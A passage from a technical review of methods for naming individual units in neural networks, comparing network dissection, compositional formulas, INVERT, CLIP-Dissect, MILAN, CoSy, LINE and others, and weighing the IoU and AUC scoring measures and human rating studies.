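*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) comes closest to meeting Freiesleben's demand. It studied neurons in a puzzle-solving network that were tied to cells where only one digit could fit. In 1,000 positions with two such cells, the researchers removed the neuron or neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The probability of the correct digit there fell by 0.59 on average, while the other cell's score hardly changed. The second cell is a good control because general damage to the network would have affected both. But these neurons are in the final layer, close to the output, and the rules of a puzzle are much more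 precise than the idea of a lamp.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tested a model in which units with similar responses lie close together. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in its image network impaired face perception, while suppressing regions selective for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected face identification. Activating 15% of the face-selective units made the model report faces in nearly all images, including images of other things. The researchers chose the units by their responses, and both suppressing and activating them had the expected effect. Grouping similar units may make this model unusually easy to disrupt in one place, so the result might not hold for an ordinary network.

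Similar tests have begun on sound. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that switching off class-specific neurons in a general audio model affected classification more than switching off random ones. With emotional speech, accuracy fell for anger and happiness and changed only slightly for other emotions. With music, accuracy for country and pop improved when their own neurons were off, and the paper suggests that the model had been relying on those neurons too much. The neurons therefore affect the output, but not always in the way their labels suggest.

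Some experiments described as causal do not test whether the network uses the matching units. *LINE* (2026) used an image editor to remove volcanoes or steam trains from photographs, and the activation of the matching units in a ResNet50 fell to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the units respond to these objects, but it does not show whether the network uses the units, because the experiment changed the images and not the units.

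*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) found a clear case where neurons matched a concept but did not explain the network's performance. The researchers identified 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar images, and restored only those neurons while the network reconstructed an image. This should have improved the reconstruction if the neurons' response to speckle was what spoiled it, but the result was no better than with six control sets of neurons.

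## How far can the name given to a unit be trusted?

Network dissection names a unit after the concept with the highest IoU, but a person looking at the images that activate the unit might reject that name or prefer another. The MIT group tested its labels on people. Critics have since questioned the scores used to choose the labels, and other researchers have tried to replace one-word labels with more exact descriptions.

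### The human rating study

Zhou and colleagues compared dissection's labels with people's names for the same units, in all five convolutional layers of the AlexNet trained on scenes. For each unit, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the image patches that activated it most strongly, described them in a short phrase and gave a confidence score. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one with the highest confidence score if the workers disagreed. Raters then judged whether the phrase was valid, and the comparison included only units whose phrase passed.

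In the test, raters saw fifteen images with the unit's active patches highlighted, along with either the human phrase or the label from network dissection. They voted on whether the words described most of the patches, without knowing where the words came from. The table shows the average share of yes votes.

| Layer | Units in the test | Human phrases | Dissection's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
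| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The results also depended on the type of concept. For object units in the last layer, dissection's labels got 75% yes votes and the human phrases 90%. For texture units, whose labels in Broden cover whole images, the figures were 39% and 96%. Scene units were the exception, with 86% for dissection's labels and 81% for the human phrases, but there were only 21 scene units.

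Most of the units tested in the first layer are colour units, and dissection's labels scored 44% on that layer, compared with 92% for the human phrases. The limits on IoU may partly explain the gap, because a unit that responds to a very common colour may get the name of a smaller thing that often has that colour.

The average of 71% yes votes is probably too high as an estimate for the whole last layer, because the test did not cover the names dissection can give to the 62 units that failed the validity check. If raters had rejected all of those names, the average would have been 54%. The same assumption gives an average of 22% for the first layer. The gap between 71% and 91% probably overstates the advantage of people over dissection, because every human phrase had already passed a similar vote. Units that people could not describe were left out, even if dissection found good names for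 them.

The raters also saw only patches that strongly activated the unit. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) argue in *CoSy* that such studies test whether a description fits the top images, which may not be typical of what the unit does. A rater who sees fifteen lamps may accept "furniture" as well as "lamp", because the rater never sees that sofas fail to activate the unit. Leavitt and Morcos want more controlled experiments with people to find out whether explanations are useful. For unit names, researchers could ask people to predict which new images will activate the unit.

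### Objections to the scores

Freiesleben says the story of network dissection is impressive but its details are not. He notes that even the best examples in the 2017 paper have an IoU of about 0.30, and takes this to mean that the unit and the concept match "only to 30%".

A low IoU doesn't necessarily mean that a unit is mostly active outside its concept, because IoU also depends on the sizes of the active region and the concept region. When the IoU is 0.30, all of the active area can lie on the concept if the concept covers 3.3 times as many pixels. If the two regions are the same size, 46% of the active area is on the concept. If the concept is smaller and lies wholly inside the active region, the figure is 30%.

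Freiesleben also objects that the paper sets the cut-off at 0.04 without explaining why. The ceiling on IoU strengthens this objection, because it makes the cut-off much easier to meet for small concepts than for large ones. The word "detector" therefore has no fixed meaning. The ranking of networks is stable under other cut-offs, but this does not justify the name of any particular unit.

The share of a unit's active area that the named concept covers is more informative than IoU, because it can reach 100% however large the concept is. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports this share for the last layer of a ResNet18, where the label assigned by network dissection covered 14% of a unit's active area on average. The share varied widely between units, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points,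 and missing outlines in the dataset may have lowered the average. Still, the typical label in that layer left most of the unit's strongest activity unexplained, and the ceiling on IoU does not account for the low coverage.

Freiesleben also reports that only a small fraction of ResNet's units exceed the 0.04 cut-off for any concept, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match a unit. The first figure does not hold for every network, since 414 of the 512 units exceeded the cut-off in the ResNet18 that Doumanoglou and colleagues dissected. We can infer little from the second figure about whether the names already given are right, because a scene classifier may have no use for many of Broden's concepts, and some concepts are too large or too small to reach 0.04. But it does count against the broader idea that networks store human concepts in single units, which is Freiesleben's main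 target.

Up to 37 units in ResNet share the label "airplane". The network may have many similar aeroplane units, or the units may differ in ways that the word "airplane" is too general to express, much as the six lamp units in the 2014 study each responded to a different type of lamp. Either way, we can't tell from the name how one of these units differs from the others.

### What a single label leaves out

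For one unit in the fourth layer of the scene network, dissection assigned the label "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". For another, it assigned the texture "chequered" where people had written "windows". A crosswalk consists of parallel lines, and a grid of windows looks chequered, so each pair of names fits many of the same images. But the two names in a pair lead to different predictions about new images. If the first unit responds to lines in general, for example, it should also be active on window blinds.

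If a unit's concept is missing from Broden, the reader can at least tell from a low score that the name may be unreliable. It is worse when a listed concept overlaps enough with the missing one, because the method can then give the unit a misleading name.

A unit's name can also be incomplete, because the method keeps only the best-matching label. One unit in GoogLeNet is active on both horses and dogs, but the method reports only one of them, even though the concept list includes both. The method also ignores activations below a threshold, so the name doesn't reflect how the unit behaves at moderate activations.

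### Searching for formulas

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the IoU score but replaced the single concept with a logical formula. In "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", for example, OR combines the pixels with either label, and AND NOT removes the blue ones. The result is an ordinary mask, which they compare with the unit's active region as before.

They tested this on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with 1,105 concepts. The number of possible formulas is far too large to check one by one. A formula from La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, gives more than 15 billion combinations of up to three concepts for the whole of Broden. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates:

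1. Score every single concept, as in network dissection, and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using AND, OR and AND NOT.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a chosen length, then return the formula with the highest IoU.

The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, with little improvement beyond that length. Network dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", which is only one, unusual example of what the unit responds to. That label had an IoU of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a formula of three concepts and 0.17 for a formula of ten. The ten-concept formula included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

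The researchers then read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 40 of the units (31%) were polysemantic, with at least some unrelated concepts in the formula. The other 88 fell into three groups:

- **Related words:** 50 units had formulas whose words clearly belong together, such as the fixtures of a bathroom.
- **A shared appearance:** 28 units had formulas whose words seem unrelated although the things look alike. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit for vertical rails, which have no label in Broden.
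- **A narrower concept:** Ten units responded to a special case of a listed concept, such as water that is not blue.

The rails unit shows that formulas can partly make up for a missing word. But the search returns only the list of things with rails, so a person has to look at the images and supply the name. This brings back some of the human interpretation that the 2017 method had removed.

### Better explanation or just a better fit

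Allowing longer formulas can hardly lower the best score, because the search also considers the shorter ones. La Rosa and Gilpin note that the highest possible IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be any length.

An extra concept can also raise the score even when the unit is inactive on most of it. Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, its label covers 5,500, and they overlap on 500. The union is 10,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.05. Using OR to add a concept that covers 4,200 other pixels, of which the unit is active on 300, increases the overlap to 800 and the union to 13,900. The IoU rises to about 0.058, so the formula now includes the added concept even though the unit is inactive on 93% of its pixels.

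In general, adding a separate concept with OR raises the score if the concept's ratio of active to inactive pixels is greater than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.05, the break-even ratio is one active pixel for every 20 inactive ones. A completely unrelated concept would usually fall short, since only about one pixel in 200 is active overall. But many loosely related concepts would reach that ratio, and the search can choose among more than a thousand concepts.

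La Rosa and colleagues compared single concepts with formulas that combine three concepts, using several measures. One measure, the share of the labelled area where the unit is active, comes from *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021).

| Average over units in ResNet18 | Single concept | Formula of three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of the active area that the label covers | 0.14 | 0.15 |
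| Share of the labelled area where the unit is active | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Share of images with the label in which the unit is active on it | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Similarity of the unit's activations when everything outside the label is hidden | 0.62 | 0.57 |

For this layer, most of the benefit of three-concept formulas over single concepts seems to be a better fit, as measured by IoU. The formulas covered hardly any more of the unit's active area, and hiding everything outside the labelled region preserved the unit's response slightly less well.

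Formulas also make units look more distinct. Mu and Andreas found that with single concepts, only 42% of the labels in the layer belonged to just one unit, and "pool table" belonged to 15. With up to three concepts, 97% of the labels were unique. This doesn't necessarily mean that units with the same one-word label have different roles, because with billions of formulas available, even very similar units will rarely get exactly the same one. For example, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as different labels.

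Several formulas may also fit a unit almost equally well. La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts. It calculates the highest score that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and discards the partial formula if another is already guaranteed to score higher. Beam search had returned a different formula for 9% of units in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. For those units, the better formulas raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet161.

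Sometimes two different formulas fit the data equally well. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no images of a ball pit in a dining room, so it cannot be used to check this. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" does not exclude ball pits in dining rooms, and it has exactly the same IoU.

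The best evidence for the formulas comes from predictions about new images. Mu and Andreas found that the unit for water that is not blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the network classified it as "grotto" instead. Several other networks made the same mistake. Another unit contributed to "clean room" and also responded to igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network classified the picture as "clean room", but this worked only in the network they had studied. Mu and Andreas picked these examples by hand, so the results do not show how often such predictions succeed. Still, a formula that merely fitted the old images would not be expected to predict these changes.

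A high IoU also doesn't show that a unit is useful. In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher on inputs that activated well-explained units (r = 0.31). Mu and Andreas found the opposite in a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another (r = −0.60). In that network, simple formulas fitted units that had learned crude shortcuts, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

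### Explaining weaker activations

Formulas do not solve the threshold problem, because Mu and Andreas still examined only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with a standard clustering method, then searched for a separate formula of three concepts for each range. A faster search made this practical by estimating each candidate's IoU from the sizes and positions of the labelled regions, and calculating the exact value only for the most promising candidates. This cut the time per unit from more than an hour to less than two minutes.

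The table shows the results for ResNet18. The researchers call a range "unspecialised" if its formula is one of a few generic ones, such as "black OR blue OR grey", that recur across many units.

| Range of activation | Mean IoU | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least informative labels get the highest scores. Weak activations cover much more of each image than strong ones, and common colours also cover large areas, so the two overlap heavily even if they are unrelated. If the activations covered a third of all pixels and the label covered half, chance alone would give an IoU of 0.25. La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks and confirmed that these labels mean little, because every range of activations got a label of this kind. A label with an IoU of 0.09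 in one range can therefore be informative even when a label with an IoU of 0.27 in another range is worthless.

The middle ranges are more useful. Some units responded to general surroundings at lower activations and to more specific things at higher ones. One unit responded to streets in all its ranges, but in more specific settings as its activation rose. Others responded to unrelated things in different ranges, such as a unit whose labels included windmills, closets and amusement parks. The researchers inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts in at least some ranges, although they warn that this is subjective. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the network uses several ranges to make a decision. A name based on a unit's strongest activations may therefore be correct for those activations but describe only part of the unit's role.

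### Dependence on the probing dataset

The probing dataset supplies the list of possible names and also determines which activations count as strong. Suppose we dissected an aeroplane unit with images that contained no aeroplanes. The threshold would fall until 0.5% of the values exceeded it, and the unit would count as active on whatever it responded to most in those images. If it responded most to pale, rounded objects, it might be labelled a bath detector.

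The name also depends on the mix of images. Even with no error in the calculation, a unit that responds to flat green surfaces might be named "grass" if the collection contains landscapes and "pool table" if it contains interiors.

La Rosa and colleagues repeated their analysis with other concept datasets and found the same general patterns, including unspecialised weak activations. But they accept that the specific labels depend on the dataset, as Ramaswamy and colleagues had observed, and they do not offer a way to get the same labels from different datasets. The resampling test by Yan and colleagues drew on a single dataset, so a label could be very stable in that test and still change with a new dataset.

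This is a practical reason to report the dataset along with the name. It also limits what we can conclude when a unit has no name. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a missing explanation as proof that a network does not represent a concept.

### Testing the measure itself

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, 2025) asked whether IoU and 17 other measures can distinguish a correct name from one that is too narrow or too broad. They describe every measure as a comparison of two lists, one of the unit's activation on each input and one of whether the concept is present in that input. This allowed them to test measures from 19 earlier studies, including studies of language models, in the same way.

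Suppose a unit is active on pets, and the six test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three. A measure computed only on the active images gives "animal" a perfect score, because all three show animals. A measure computed only on images of the concept gives "dog" a perfect score, because the unit is active on both dogs. IoU gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

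Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for measures of how well a concept matches a unit. In the missing labels test, they deleted about half of the correct concept's labels at random. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of labels by adding the concept's label to random inputs. A reliable measure should give a lower score after either change. They ran both tests on units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. For a measure to pass, its score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every test.

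Only five measures passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which ranks names in the same order as IoU) and AUPRC, which is designed for rare concepts. The table shows the results on real units for four of the 18 measures. The last column comes from another experiment, on units whose correct concept the researchers already knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer. It shows how well each measure ranked correct names above incorrect ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing scores about 0.

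| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Ranking of known names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Share of active inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |

IoU passes because it penalises both missing and extra labels. If a unit matches a concept perfectly, deleting half the labels lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5, and so does doubling them. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept agree, fails because most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept. These inputs all count as agreements and make up most of the score, so a few wrong labels barely change it.

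The last row affects how to interpret the human rating study. Asking raters whether a name describes the top patches in effect measures the share of active inputs that show the concept. That measure never fell when the researchers added labels, so it cannot detect a name that is too broad. The 71% of yes votes for dissection's labels therefore shows that many names fit the images that activate the unit, but not how many other things the same name covers. IoU takes those into account, so it is a stricter test in this respect.

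Correlation probably did better than IoU because it uses the full range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues add that no single threshold suits every unit. IoU did worse in their experiment even though they chose the best threshold for each setting on a small sample of units, whereas network dissection always uses the same percentage.

They describe their tests as a minimum requirement, so passing does not make IoU reliable in every situation. They also recommend evaluating an explanation on different data from that used to find it. This is especially important for formulas, because a search through so many combinations can easily find one that fits a particular set of images by chance. Neither test evaluates the choice of vocabulary. Switching from IoU to correlation would change how the method ranks the concepts in Broden, but it would not add missing concepts such as "horizontal lines".

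## Can units be named without segmentation labels?

Researchers who study image networks would also like to do without outlined images, because outlining takes a lot of human work and fixes the vocabulary in advance. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, point out that adding a concept to Broden means outlining it in a new set of images. Using a segmentation network's predictions instead still depends on outlines, because that network learned from them and can label only the concepts they cover.

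The alternatives need other things instead: labels for whole images, people's descriptions of units, or a model that already links images with words.

### Labels for whole images

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, need to know only which images contain a concept. Their method, INVERT, averages a unit's activation map to get one number per image. It then forms every possible pair of one image with the concept and one without, and scores the unit by how often the image with the concept has the higher activation:

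AUC = pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation / all pairs

AUC stands for "area under the curve" because it equals the area under a graph. A value of 1 means the unit separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

For example, suppose a unit's average activation is 9 and 4 on two photographs with lamps, and 6, 3, 1 and 0 on four without. The lamp photograph has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. To calculate an IoU for the same photographs, we have to choose a threshold. If only the 9 counts as active, the IoU is 1/2. If everything from 4 upwards counts, it is 2/3.

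AUC therefore needs no threshold. It also avoids the ceiling that IoU puts on large concepts, since it can reach 1 however common the concept is. But it is poor at detecting names that are too narrow. Suppose 1,000 photographs include ten dogs, five of them terriers, and a unit responds equally to all ten dogs and to nothing else. Its AUC is 1 for "dog" and still above 0.99 for "terrier", because the other five dogs make up only five of the 995 images without terriers. The IoU would fall from 1 to 0.5. AUC is one of the measures that failed the sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues.

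Bykov and colleagues noticed the same tendency in practice. Their search usually returned a single ImageNet class, so they added a setting for the minimum share of images a name must cover. For one unit in a ResNet18, a formula for three kinds of large vehicle covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. When the name had to cover at least 1%, the best formula was about motor vehicles and public transport, with an AUC of 0.82.

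INVERT also calculates how likely such a separation would be by chance, which network dissection does not. The vocabulary in these experiments had 1,473 entries (ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories). At the usual 5% level, a unit unrelated to any of them would still pass the test for about 74, so passing means little for the best match unless the test corrects for the number of entries searched.

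Bykov and colleagues compared the two methods on output units, whose correct names they knew. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named between 73% and 87% of them correctly, and network dissection about 19%. This was a hard test for network dissection, because an output unit in a classifier has no activation map and the masks were made from rectangles around the objects. In two segmentation networks, whose outputs do have maps, INVERT scored 98.8% and network dissection 95.1% in one, and both scored 95.2% in the other.

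The main practical gain is that adding a concept takes little work. INVERT had named one ResNet18 unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues suspected that some units respond to Chinese watermarks, so they stamped random Chinese text on 50 images and Latin text on 50 others. With these in the dataset, the unit's best name became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit also has one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", so the network may partly recognise cartons by the watermarks on their photographs.

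### Labels and a knowledge base

Another approach replaces the score with logical reasoning. *Concept induction*, as its developers call it, starts from photographs that come with a list of the objects in them. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) describes an early version, which used the ten scene types with the most images in ADE20K, a version of the ADE collection:

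1. Find the unit's highest activation on any image. Under one of the rules tested, images that reach at least half of it are positive examples, and the rest are negative examples.
2. Link the objects in each image to a knowledge base, which records facts such as "a sofa is a piece of furniture".
3. Search for a description that is true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones.
4. Collect new images of the proposed concept from Google and check whether they activate the unit.

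*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) uses a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia as its knowledge base. Searching this hierarchy can produce a name that no image has as a label. If the positive examples contain sofas, benches and armchairs, the search could return "seat". Real units rarely divide images so cleanly, and an exact search through so many classes would take too long, so the researchers use a faster approximate search.

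The fourth step is a stricter test than a good fit to the original images, because a name that fitted them by accident should fail on new ones. But photographs from a search engine also show objects in their typical surroundings, so a unit that detects bedside tables might pass a test on pictures of bedside lamps.

### Matching units with words

CLIP-Dissect needs no labels at all, because it uses CLIP, the model trained to match images with text. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers and a piece of text into another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how well they match. Oikarinen and Weng use these scores in place of labels:

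1. Choose a set of images and a list of words. The images need no labels, and the list can be as simple as the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Use CLIP to score every word against every image.
3. Run the images through the network under study, and average each unit's activation map to get one number per image.
4. Give each unit the word whose scores best match its activations.

The last step depends heavily on how we measure the match. The measure that worked best uses the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly. A word scores higher if it fits those images and lower if it also fits the top images of other units in the layer. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the word's probability for this unit's top images and its probability for an average unit's. For example, if "room" has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and "lamp" has 0.3 and 0.01, then "room" scores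 0 and "lamp" scores 3.4, so the unit is named "lamp".

With ImageNet's class names as the word list, this measure gave the correct name to 95% of the output units in a ResNet-50, compared with 16% for cosine similarity, a simpler measure. Output units are an easy case, though, because training ties each one to a named class. The authors themselves judged the names given to 500 hidden units and found that about 65% fitted well.

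The fairest comparison between CLIP-Dissect and network dissection used a ResNet18 trained on scenes, and covered the 267 output units whose class names appear in Broden. Both methods used Broden's images and vocabulary, but only network dissection used the dataset's labels. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the units correctly and network dissection 44%. For five layers of a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect took under four minutes and network dissection took more than four hours.

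CLIP-Dissect can find concepts that are missing from the images. Oikarinen and Weng ran it on ImageNet output units with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that includes no dogs or birds. It still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. Network dissection could not have done this, since the IoU with an absent concept is always 0. However, accuracy over all classes fell from 95% to 46% with this set, so the choice of images still matters.

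### Describing units in sentences

MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022), writes a phrase to describe each unit, whereas all the methods so far choose from a list. The researchers showed people the 15 images that most strongly activated a unit, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. They collected descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks, with three people describing each unit, and trained a captioning model on these descriptions.

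For a new unit, the captioning model generates phrases that a person might use to describe the marked regions. MILAN then favours phrases that are likely for this unit but not for units in general, much as CLIP-Dissect does with words. Phrases can express relations that are hard to include in a list of concepts. For example, one unit responds to grass near animals but not to grass on its own.

On four networks left out of MILAN's training, its descriptions were closer to people's than network dissection's labels were. On a measure of text similarity, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 and network dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. The measure may favour MILAN because people also wrote phrases, while network dissection gives only a word. MILAN can also fail on unfamiliar things; for example, it described brass instruments as noodle dishes. Sometimes it described the surroundings instead of the marked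 region.

### Testing a description on generated images

These methods had all been tested differently, which made them hard to compare, so Kopf and colleagues designed CoSy as a common test. It gives a unit's proposed description to an image generator, runs the generated pictures through the network, and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. If the description is right, the generated pictures should activate the unit more strongly.

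The test worked on output units with known names. The correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, while random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Kopf and colleagues then tested 50 hidden units near the end of each of six networks.

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Objects | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | Objects | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
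| ViT-B/16 | Objects | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | Objects | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | Scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT and CLIP-Dissect clearly beat MILAN, but which of the two is better is less certain. Three of CoSy's developers also developed INVERT, and they acknowledge that the test may favour it because INVERT chooses names by AUC. On their other measure, the difference in average activation, CLIP-Dissect did better in five of the six networks.

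MILAN's low scores partly reflect vague descriptions such as "similar patterns", which an image generator cannot turn into useful images. A person might still find "white areas" a fair description of a unit. All the methods also did worse in earlier layers, where units tend to respond to features that are hard to describe.

Like AUC, CoSy gives high scores to names that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, generated images of terriers will activate it strongly, and "terrier" will score close to the maximum. By contrast, people asked whether a name fits the unit's top images will accept names that are too broad.

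### Which methods do best now?

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a human test that can detect both kinds of error. Raters see a name and a set of photographs, and mark the photographs that show the named concept. The researchers calculate how well these answers correlate with the unit's activations over the whole ImageNet validation set. Labelling every photograph would have cost about $108,000, but they reduced the cost to $720 by choosing the most informative photographs and combining the answers statistically.

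They compared five methods on 100 units from each of two networks, with one concept per unit. Three of the methods are newer or have not come up yet:

- **Linear Explanations** describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and fits the weights to the unit's activations. The concept scores come from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.
- **Describe-and-Dissect** has language models describe and summarise the top images.
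- **MAIA** gives a language model tools for running its own experiments, such as generating and editing images.

| Method | Correlation in ResNet-50 | Correlation in ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |

Linear Explanations came first in both networks, probably because it fits the whole range of activations instead of only the highest. Its lead over the runner-up is small, given standard errors between 0.009 and 0.018. The lead grows when the researchers combine the raters' answers with SigLIP's predictions, but SigLIP also supplied the labels for Linear Explanations. The researchers also developed both methods with the highest averages. It seems safer to conclude that large language models brought no clear advantage, and that a single concept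 describes most of these units poorly, whichever method is used to choose it.

Network dissection did not reach the human test. In an earlier automated comparison, it scored 0.12 on the ResNet-50 and 0.03 on the transformer, while Linear Explanations scored 0.24 and 0.30. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the lack of animal species in Broden, and say that network dissection might do better on scene networks or earlier layers.

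Two methods from 2026 use generated images to both find and test names. *LINE* starts with a list of ImageNet classes that activate the unit. Given this list and its scores, a language model proposes a new concept. An image generator then draws five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that covers the three highest-scoring ones. For one unit, the process moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

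LINE averaged an AUC of 0.95 on CoSy and beat CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect in all six combinations of network and training data. But LINE searches for descriptions whose generated images activate the unit, which is nearly what CoSy measures. When LINE's developers instead correlated activations with SigLIP's scores on images, Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE in both scene networks.

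In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use generated images to reject poor names for units. They first set aside units whose strongest activations hardly stand out from their typical ones. They then group each remaining unit's top image regions, use CLIP to propose names for each group, and generate pictures of each name to check whether they activate the unit. One unit's top images produced the names "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", but the unit activated on 98% of the pictures generated for the first name and only 26% of those for the second.

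On average, the names the method kept activated their units in 86% of generated pictures, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for network dissection. Much of that lead is expected, because the method removes names that do badly on this measure. On output units, where no such filter decides the result, its names were about as close to the true ones as CLIP-Dissect's.

No single method is therefore best. Linear Explanations has the strongest support from human judgements. LINE has the highest scores on generated images, but its main comparison leaves out Linear Explanations.

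### What is lost without outlines

INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and concept induction reduce each activation map to a single number, or to a yes or no, for the whole image. The map still shows where the unit is active, but these methods do not check whether the concept is in the same place. This again makes it hard to tell a lamp unit from a bedside-table unit.

MILAN and the method by Ji and colleagues keep some of this information, because they describe only the active regions. That narrows down what the unit could be responding to, but a region around a lamp may still include the edge of the table. Generated images could help separate the lamp from the table, since we can ask for a lamp on a bare floor. This works only if the generator draws what we ask for and leaves out the usual surroundings.

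Network dissection's names changed less than CLIP-Dissect's when Yan and colleagues ran both methods on many resampled versions of the same image set. They suggest this may be because network dissection uses location. Network dissection also tended to give concrete names, while CLIP-Dissect gave some units abstract ones such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". But CLIP-Dissect's names were more varied and sometimes included concepts that network dissection had missed.

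### What would a signal need?

Without segmentation labels, much of the human labelling comes indirectly through another model, CLIP, which learned to link a picture of a lamp with the word "lamp" from a huge number of images paired with text. CLIP's mistakes can therefore end up in the unit names, as the segmentation network's mistakes can in the 2020 version of network dissection.

Such a model also has to cover the subject. Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may not work on specialised material such as astronomical images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) used MedGemma, a model built for medical images and text, both to describe the features and to judge the descriptions. MedGemma did these tasks separately, but a gap in its medical knowledge could affect both.

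The table sets out what each approach would need if the input were a signal over time.

| Approach | What it needs for images | Equivalent for signals |
|---|---|---|
| INVERT | A label for each whole image | A label for each whole recording |
| Concept induction | A list of objects in each image and a hierarchy of concepts | A list of events in each recording and a hierarchy of events |
| MILAN | People's descriptions of active regions | Experts' descriptions of active stretches |
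| CLIP-Dissect, or Linear Explanations with SigLIP | A model trained on images and text | A model trained on the same kind of signal and text |
| LINE and CoSy | A generator that turns text into images | A generator that turns text into realistic signals |

INVERT is the easiest to apply to time series, because many recordings already have a label such as a diagnosis. But a diagnosis describes the patient, while a unit may respond to one wave within a heartbeat. INVERT could name that wave only if some recordings had it and others did not. CLIP-Dissect could in principle name it without such labels, if someone had already trained a model to match the wave's shape to its name.

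## Why can the method not simply be run on a time series?

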